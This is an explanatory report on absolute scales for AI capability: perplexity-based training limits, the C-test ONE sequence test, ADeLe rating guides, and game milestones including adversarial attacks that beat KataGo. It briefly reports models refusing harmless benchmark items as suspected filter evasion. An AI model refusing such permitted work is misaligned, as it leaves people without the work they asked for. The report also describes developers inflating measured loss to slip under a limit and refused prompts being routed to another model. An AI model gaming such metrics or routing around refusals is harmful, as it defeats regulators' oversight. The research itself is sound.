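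Loss has practical advantages over scales based on people or other models. It changes continuously, so developers can see small improvements, and a loss test doesn't run out of hard items as quickly as a benchmark does. It also reflects progress from any cause, including AI systems that do AI research. Measuring the computing power used in training would miss much of this progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

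Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. This is urgent because Pachocki expects models between 0.68 and 0.70 to be harder to audit and more aware of when they are being tested, as well as more capable.

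### How closely loss follows capability

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave good evidence that loss is linked to capability. The study tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress similar text, such as Python code for the coding benchmarks. In each area, the models' average scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95. However, the study covered base models, which have completed only pretraining, and it came out before the first reasoning models.

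Since then, developers have found ways to make models much more capable with almost no change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later. On the ECI, the two models are 27 points apart. Loss alone would show almost no progress over those years, when models learned to reason at length.

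Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection to a limit based on loss. The table shows the four OpenAI models Kaplan compared, with their losses and Anthropic's scores as Faisal reports them. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores, which come from different tests.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
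| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Both indices rank the models in the same order, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored about ten points higher on capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

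Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted by Faisal). The table supports both claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were released without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and the one with the lower loss is clearly more capable. Loss is therefore still a good way to compare pretrained models, as it was for Huang and colleagues, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers can add a great deal of capability after that, and how much they can add can't be predicted from the loss.

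In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this addition for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula that predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss explained 90 percent of the variation. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points per year of release (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The leading open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress would have continued at a constant loss.

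If the same proportion applies to the leading laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came with the first reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained 18 points at a constant loss in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. A developer at the limit would also move researchers and computing power from pretraining to the methods still allowed.

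### Loss as a limit

Kaplan expects this shift. A cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that current pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further reinforcement learning. Such a system could then probably help build better ones without exceeding the cap.

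Developers could also deliberately raise the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing one, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. A regulator would notice this immediately, but there are less obvious versions. For example, a developer could multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 10 percent to nonsense tokens, which the finished product filters out. Users would notice nothing, yet the loss would rise by 0.105 (the negative logarithm of 0.9), which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

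Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain a suspicious model to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change the loss. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity very easy to game, because a developer can surely raise it while hardly hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though anyone willing to sabotage a model's predictions on a known text could game perplexity too.

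A limit on finished models also wouldn't stop developers from discovering better training methods, as Lorica and Larsen et al. both point out. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods, capabilities could rise very quickly. Larsen et al. still favor the proposal because they think the gap left by reinforcement learning makes a limit on loss incomplete but not harmful, and that a modest first standard could be improved once developers adopt it. Their argument is a reasonable defense of using loss as one of several limits, but it gives little support for using loss as the measure of general intelligence that Pachocki has in mind.

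Kaplan's alternative has three parts, according to Faisal:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors would check the figures inside the laboratories, since the most capable models may never be public. The capability score covers what loss misses, but using it means depending again on a supply of hard benchmarks. Loss can also be measured earlier, before developers have spent months on reinforcement learning. A regulator who wanted a warning before a dangerous model existed would have reason to ask for both measures.

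### How absolute the scale is

The scale has a fixed zero, but its other values depend on several choices, including how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600. If the first developer divides the text into 1,300 tokens, the loss per token is 2.0. If the second divides it into 1,625 shorter tokens, the loss per token is 1.6, and the second model looks better although it is not.

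In practice, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim points out, so Anthropic would reach an uncorrected limit sooner. An easy correction is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. This gives both models in the example the same result, about 0.63 bits per character if the text has 6,000 characters. Several OpenAI researchers replied to Davidmanheim that they could adjust for this. But OpenAI changed its own tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published curve may not account for that change.

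The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than their predecessors, so Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration in 2026 may partly be an artifact. OpenAI also concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out text. In Ivanov's results, though, the open-weight models' losses on web pages, code and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly affected the main estimate. The correlations were sometimes weaker for individual collections of text, and they might disappear entirely in models tuned to pass a limit on one collection. Anthropic measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one text for everybody to use.

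No model can reach a loss of zero, whatever text is used. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason, and even a perfect predictor can only give each name its correct probability. The lowest possible loss is therefore above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of the proposal. Without knowing the floor, we can't tell how much of the avoidable loss has been removed so far. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed nearly half of it if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if the floor is 0.30.

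### What a lower loss leaves open

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Code, for example, is full of closing brackets and repeated names that any competent model predicts well. Suppose one token in a thousand requires difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability assigned to the correct token in those cases from 1 percent to 90 percent. This would be a dramatic new ability, but it would lower the loss by only 0.0045, about a thirtieth of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. A model could achieve the same reduction by becoming slightly better at predicting how code is formatted.

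We therefore can't infer which abilities a model has from its loss value. OpenAI could mark where major mathematics appeared on its curve only after it had appeared. Pachocki says that nobody knows what the capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 will be, and that developers may not yet be testing for them. METR's horizons at least describe a kind of work, but a regulator who learns that a model has reached 0.69 still has to find out whether it can design a pathogen or break into a bank.

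*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8, so its average loss is 0.50. The second is right 90 percent of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.999, so its loss on each mistake is 6.9 and its average loss is 0.69. The second model is better for someone who only needs correct answers, but the first may be better for someone who needs to know when to distrust an answer, and its lower loss reflects that.

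### People at the same task

Testing people on next-word prediction might be a way to connect loss to human ability. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran a similar test in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), though to measure English rather than people. Shannon asked a person to guess a passage letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right about 80 percent of the time.

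The list of guess counts is a compressed version of the passage. An identical twin who would guess in the same order could use it to recover every letter, and because most entries are 1, it takes little space to store. From the frequencies of the counts, Shannon estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 for letters and spaces chosen at random. In 1951 people were the best predictors of English available, so it was sensible to use their guesses to estimate the minimum number of bits per letter.

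Language models now predict the next token better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had people play a game of guessing the next token in web text. Regular players were right about 30 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 49 percent of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters, small even for 2022, beat nearly every participant.

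On a scale anchored to human prediction, that small model would have counted as superhuman, although it could not reliably write a sensible page or do simple arithmetic. The comparison is misleading because the model was trained only to predict tokens, which people rarely need to do. A reader can understand an argument without estimating the probability of its next word. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI exceeds people, measured by perplexity, but they can't find the human level by asking programmers to guess OpenAI's code one token at a time, because the programmers would probably predict it worse than models that can't do their jobs.

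## Measuring difficulty from the task itself

Pretraining loss needs no human experts or rival models, but it doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Another kind of absolute scale aims to calculate how hard a task is from the task alone. If that worked, we could rate a test's difficulty before anyone had taken it, even if no person or machine could pass it yet. Human and model-referenced scales can't do this because they need results from people or models first. METR can't time a task that nobody has finished, and Rasch's model gives no finite difficulty to an item that everybody fails.

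The idea is plausible because setting a hard problem can be much easier than solving it. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product. Whoever sets the problem knows the answer from the start, and the number of digits roughly indicates the difficulty.

### Chess moves scored by an engine

With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, regardless of who is playing. Computers have worked out the result for all positions with up to seven pieces. For the rest, researchers use a strong chess program, called an engine, to estimate each side's advantage in fractions of a pawn. If White's best move would keep a lead of 0.5 pawns and the move White plays keeps only 0.2, that move has reduced White's lead by 0.3 pawns.

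In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess engine called Crafty to compare world champions from different eras. For each champion, they averaged how much worse the moves played in title matches were than the engine's best moves. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average, but he also tended to reach simpler positions, where good moves are easier to find. Guid and Bratko therefore estimated each position's complexity from how much the engine's choice of best move changed as it searched deeper.

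In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth converted the quality of moves into ratings. Using a stronger engine, Rybka, they modelled how likely players at each rating level were to choose each available move. They found that players with the same rating had played about equally well in different decades, so chess ratings had hardly inflated. Game results alone can't show whether ratings have inflated, because the pool of players keeps changing.

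These measurements depend on the engine, though not on the opponent. Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions it was evaluating. If a champion sees further than the engine, a brilliant move counts as a mistake, and players whose style resembles the engine's get too much credit. Guid and Bratko replied that the ranking stayed much the same when Crafty searched to different depths. The objection matters much less for human games now that engines are far stronger than people. It still applies to measuring the engines themselves, because only other engines of similar strength are available to evaluate them.

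### Difficulty as the cost of a search

The theory of computation has a definition of difficulty that doesn't mention any player. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used it in 2007 to define universal intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score that some researchers would use for progress beyond human-level AI. They imagine an agent that acts in every environment a computer could simulate and earns rewards in each. Its score is

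intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward,

where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Simple environments therefore count most, but every environment counts a little.

Nobody can calculate this score. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to know that every shorter program fails to produce it. Some of those programs will still be running when we check, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop. We can lower our estimate of K by finding a shorter program, but we have no general way to confirm that it is the shortest.

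The score also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, however stupid, some choice of language gives it a score close to the maximum.

In 1973 Leonid Levin had proposed a measure that avoids the first of these problems by including running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(running time in steps).

Suppose we are looking for an unknown 30-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps to run. There are 2³⁰ candidates, so running each for 2²⁰ steps takes 2⁵⁰ steps. The logarithm of that number is 50, which is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, so each additional bit in this sum doubles the work of a blind search. If a 42-bit program produces the same result in only 16 steps, its sum is 46 bits, and Kt uses the lower sum. Kt is computable because, once we have found a sum of 46 bits, only finitely many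 programs, each run for a limited number of steps, could give a lower one.

### Sequences priced by a language model

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) used Levin's measure to build C-test ONE, a test for language models. Each item is a sequence to continue, as in many intelligence tests. The original C-test of 1998 measured difficulty with programs for a very primitive computer that had no built-in facts about the world. C-test ONE replaces that computer with a language model, which already encodes facts such as the days of the week and the kings of England, and the programs are instructions in English.

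The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a single inexpensive graphics card. The measure counts the bits needed to compress an instruction with the model's predictions, so an instruction with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. Instead of running time, it uses the logarithm of the number of tokens the model writes while following the instruction.

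For example, one item alternates between Michelin stars (one to three), basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter). Without help, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" for the next taste, because the sequence showed only four. The hint "5 basic tastes" was enough for it to continue correctly with "umami". The hint adds 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model wrote add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. The stars and days add nothing, because anyone can see them in the sequence.

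Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented 151 items, combining facts to recall with operations such as reversing a word. Each item then had to pass three checks:

- Following the rule repeatedly has to give the same sequence. This left 107 items.
- The correct continuation has to be the only defensible one. This left 71.
- The reference model has to write the correct continuation after reading the visible terms and some description of the rule, or with no description at all. This left 51, which Hernández-Orallo calls certified.

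The check for a single defensible answer matters because any finite sequence can continue in many ways. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if each letter appears once more than the one before it, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. To find such cases, Gemini writes rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue the sequence differently. A rival disqualifies the item if it takes less than 20.6 bits more to encode than the intended rule. This margin is the length of the shortest clause that adds an exception to a rule.

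In the example with tastes, the model assigns the intended rule 131.5 bits without seeing the sequence, so the item passes only if every rival rule gets more than 152.1 bits. The item failed with five terms visible, because a rule that repeats those five terms got 138.9 bits. It passed with 13 terms visible, when the lowest rival got 165 bits.

This check depends on what the reference model rates as natural. The most common wrong answer to the same item returned to "sweet" after four tastes, as Qwen3-14B had done. Someone taught that there are four basic tastes could reasonably defend that answer. It counts as wrong because Qwen3-14B rated the rival rules that the composer tried as too unnatural. This is weaker evidence than a proof that only one answer makes sense.

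### How well the prices predict success

Twelve models made three attempts at each item, and an attempt counted as a success only if it gave all of the next five terms correctly. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and its average success rate was −0.79, with a 95 percent interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A value of −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. The table groups the certified items by difficulty.

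| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, as in item response theory. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an ability of 143 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, has an ability of about 160. Ten of the twelve models also have an ECI score, and the two rankings correlate at +0.76. Because the ECI comes from entirely different tests, this is good evidence that the sequences measure something broader than skill at sequences.

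It is weaker evidence for Levin's formula in particular. Leaving out running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Counting the characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it gives −0.68, so a much cruder measure captures most of the correlation. Hernández-Orallo replies that character counts do much worse with the other two reference models in the study, and on the harder half of the items. On that harder half, the full measure correlates at −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, and the character count at −0.31. Hernández-Orallo keeps running time because it may matter more in long agent tasks, where a short instruction can lead to millions of tokens of work. The current items can't be used to test this.

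Anthropic's models often refused to answer, possibly because the stranger sequences looked like attempts to get around their safety filters. They refused mainly the harder items. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass a refused request to another model, which apparently supplied about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Excluding the remaining non-answers leaves the overall correlation at −0.79, but the ability estimates for Anthropic's models are less certain than those for the other models.

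### Items beyond the strongest model

The range from about 190 to 380 bits matters most for the scale's purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted chance of success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Qwen3-14B, a far weaker model, can still check the answers to these items because it is given the rule and only has to follow it, while GPT-5.6 Sol has to discover the rule.

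One of these items, at 303 bits, lists the colours of snooker balls in order, each with a number. The colours are easy to continue. Each number is calculated by multiplying the term's position by the ball's value, squaring the result, adding up its digits, adding the position, reversing the digits and halving the result if it is even. All twelve models failed all three attempts. Nearly all continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong.

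This region contains only ten items, three of them above 300 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 27 percent of its attempts and solved two of the ten items most of the time. With so few items, its true rate of solving them could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. We can conclude that a small model can produce items that the best models mostly fail, but we can't tell exactly where the region begins or how quickly success falls within it.

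The difficulties can also be too high, because Kt is the lowest value that any working description gives, and the search may have missed a description with a lower one. Two of the ten items, at 237 and 242 bits, are probably overestimated in this way. The descriptions that worked for Qwen3-14B spelled out whole lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models solved these items in most of their attempts. The other eight items were hard for those six models too. More searching would lower some of the values, but it couldn't prove that any of them was the lowest possible.

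In theory, an item with a low Kt can also be very hard to solve. Cipher designers look for rules that are short and quick to run but leave no visible trace in the output. A sequence made with such a rule would have a low Kt but look like random noise. Hernández-Orallo answers that Qwen3-14B can't work through a cipher without running code, so it could not certify the item. This keeps such items out of the current test, but a reference model that could run code would certify them.

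### Changing the reference model

The choice of reference model considerably affects an item's measured difficulty. One item reverses the names of the months, keeps the first three letters and adds a number, so January and February become yra1 and yra2. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence after the hint "Month names reversed", which makes the item's difficulty 50 bits. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both needed the whole rule. The same item's difficulty is 114 bits with Qwen3-8B and 128 bits with Phi-4-reasoning.

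The three reference models also certify different items. Qwen3-8B certified 32, with a correlation of −0.53 between difficulty and success. Phi-4-reasoning certified 38, with a correlation of −0.72. When Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning were tested on 28 items both had certified, each model's own difficulty values predicted its results better than the other model's did. Hernández-Orallo therefore excludes reference models from the rankings.

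Hernández-Orallo mainly replies that the choice hardly changes the ranking of the twelve models. The ranking based on Qwen3-14B correlates at 0.99 with the one based on Qwen3-8B and at 0.92 with the one based on Phi-4-reasoning. The abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are also nearly proportional to those measured with Qwen3-14B. They are about 1.46 times as large, with no clear shift of the zero point, much as a length in feet is a fixed multiple of the same length in metres. This supports Hernández-Orallo's claim to have a ratio scale, although twelve models are a small sample and two of them have abilities close to zero.

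If the proportionality holds, the choice of reference model affects the size of the scale's unit but not its zero. The scale is then absolute in the sense that the difficulties don't depend on any test-taker's results, so adding a thirteenth model would leave every number unchanged. It still needs a fixed reference model, as the metre once needed a particular metal bar. But a language model's files can be copied exactly and kept forever, so this dependence is less serious than relying on a changing pool of competitors.

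Another remedy is to use several reference models and take the lowest difficulty any of them gives for each item. This gives 62 items and again a correlation of −0.79. But it doesn't help at the top of the scale, because only Qwen3-14B certified the ten items above 190 bits. Nobody has yet checked that part of the scale with an independent reference.

The larger limitation is that every item is a sequence, and the themes come mostly from English-speaking and Western culture. Hernández-Orallo presents C-test ONE as a demonstration and suggests small games as a next step. Until someone builds tests from such games, an ability of 160 bits describes only how well a model discovers hidden rules in lists. The correlation with the ECI suggests that this skill is related to other skills in current models, but a developer could weaken this correlation by training a future model on millions of generated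 sequences.

### Rating what a task demands

Most useful work can't be reduced to a hidden rule, so other researchers estimate difficulty by reading the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, the framework that Romero and colleagues later adapted. Hernández-Orallo worked on both. ADeLe consists of 18 rating guides, each of which describes levels from 0 to "5 or more" for one kind of demand and gives three example items per level.

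Eleven guides cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which is called its volume. Rating volume separately prevents the common mistake of confusing a longer item with one that demands more skill. If a tester puts ten easy sums into one item and requires all ten answers to be right, the item becomes harder to pass, but it needs no better grasp of arithmetic. A number outside the 18 scales measures how unlikely a lucky guess is.

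GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks in this way. The ratings show that some benchmarks don't measure quite what they are supposed to. A set of civil service exam questions, described as a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on most of the other skills. Several tests of reasoning about time contain almost no hard items, so a high score reveals little about how well a model handles harder ones.

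To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the items for which no other demand is rated higher, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 percent of the selected items correctly. If testers included the hardest items 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40, but the ability would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

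Other models' results don't affect this number. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI can be measured this way, although educational testing has usually needed a population of test-takers. Language models can cheaply apply a rating guide to thousands of items, so the difficulties are known before testing, and an AI system can answer thousands of items without getting tired.

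The best evidence for ADeLe is that its ratings predict success on items a model hasn't tried. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict, from an item's ratings, whether each of 15 language models would solve it. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they had trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. Each figure is the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

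| Items to predict | From ADeLe's ratings | From the text, with a trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings did as well as the much more resource-intensive method on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. They can also be used to explain a prediction in words. If an item is at level 4 for logical reasoning and a model's ability there is 2, we would expect the model to fail because the item requires more logical reasoning than it can do. Average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't distinguish between items.

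The predictions became less reliable on new benchmarks, mainly for the reasoning models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very hard items. A model can also fail a task it is able to do, for example because it is overcautious. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that accounting for a model's tendencies as well, such as how readily it takes risks, improved predictions in their experiments.

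### Rating guides written by people

ADeLe's levels depend on human judgment. People chose the 18 demands, wrote the descriptions and selected the examples. They also spaced the levels according to how many people could solve an item, using a rule of thumb drawn partly from education statistics. Romero and colleagues later tried to replace this rule with estimates for the world population. The scale is therefore independent of other AI systems, but its unit is based on human performance.

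Zhou and colleagues checked whether different readers understand the guides the same way. Five of the researchers rated samples of 50 items for each scale. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. People and a language model can apply the guides consistently, though consistent ratings can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues accept that there are no true levels to compare the ratings with, and offer the successful predictions as the real test. That answer is fair within the range where they have predictions to check.

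It doesn't settle what happens above that range. Few items in the collection are at level 5 or more. To extend the scale, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of guides that would divide those items into levels from 5 to "10 or more". Someone would have to describe a level-8 problem in logical reasoning and provide examples. Some of the five raters' disagreements already came from items beyond their expertise, and a rater who can't solve a problem may not see what makes it hard.

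An open conjecture in mathematics may take one line to state, but that line doesn't show whether the shortest proof has ten pages or ten thousand. C-test ONE avoids this problem because its items begin with a known rule. For the same reason, it can't be applied to a question whose answer nobody knows. Testers can therefore produce puzzles of known difficulty even for systems stronger than any that exist, but they can't know how hard it is to prove a particular conjecture or cure a particular disease until somebody does it.

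## What "human-level" and "beat the champion" show about competence

When an AI system beats a champion or reaches human level on a test, people usually conclude much more than that single result shows. They expect the system to keep winning, to do the other things that a person with the same result can do, and to have no serious weaknesses. These expectations are nearly always right for human champions, but each one needs separate evidence for an AI system.

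### Whether the winner will keep winning

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of winning a match of that length, so the result was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 as the year programs surpassed the best human players. That year the program Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's 2,851, then the highest rating any person had achieved. The date is approximate because programs' ratings on that list are based mainly on games against each other.

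The evidence from Go has a similar gap. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but the match had only three games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) cites a later result, in which a new version of AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100 in October 2017, or odds of about 8 to 1. Even if the May version would have won only 11 percent of the games in a long series against Ke Jie, at odds of 1 to 8, the October version would have been his equal.

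Grace's calculation assumes that odds multiply from one opponent to the next, as all ratings do. The assumption is reasonable for opponents who play Go in the usual way, and nobody seriously doubts that the best programs would beat the best people in a long series of such games. The assumption failed when researchers trained an opponent solely to beat one program.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

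In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They try to enclose territory and can capture an enemy group by surrounding it completely. In 2022 the strongest publicly available program was KataGo, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it.

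The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. A program that starts from random play would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

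Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules that Go programs use. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still change the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

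KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. The table shows how the ring attack did against the unrepaired version.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human player when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

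The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle that no rating can represent. Applied only to the games between the two programs, Elo's formula would place the adversary about 620 points above KataGo.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe the people who can do this as experts, so a casual player might not manage it, but even these experts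 could not have beaten the programs with ordinary play.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's long record of wins did not reveal it. Such a record is better evidence about a human champion, because all strong human players learn early to check by counting whether a group is about to be captured.

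### Attempts to repair the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the ring attack is an ordinary bug that developers can fix once they know about it. The paper tried three defences, training new attackers against each defended program and measuring how often the attackers won.

| Defence | Method | Wins by new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample positions | A small share of KataGo's practice games starts from positions where a ring attack is under way | 91% at 512 positions per move (December 2023 version), 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
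| Repeated rounds | Researchers train KataGo against an attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, nine times | 81% at 512 positions per move, 42% at 65,536 |
| A different network | A new professional-level program uses another type of neural network, a vision transformer | Ring attacks still beat it |

After nine rounds of training, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker that won 81 percent was new to it, and took less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were again ring attacks, with the ring or the stones inside it arranged a little differently. People hardly notice these differences and find every version equally easy to counter.

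One attacker uses a new exploit. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, as if it could recapture, when a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input directly marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face the positions that would expose what it has learned wrongly.

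The defences did make attacks require more resources, and Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it was far above human level and had trained for a game in which every opponent looks for weaknesses. The 2017 milestone supports forecasts about games against people who play normally, but forecasting how a system will perform against people searching for a flaw, such as fraudsters facing an automated bank, requires testers who search for one too.

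### What one score says about others

We expect a good lawyer to write clear letters and a chess champion to learn a new card game quickly. This expectation has a statistical basis. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and researchers have found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests since. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.6, people who are two standard deviations above average in one will be, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average in the other. An employer can therefore use one exam result to estimate skills the exam didn't test.

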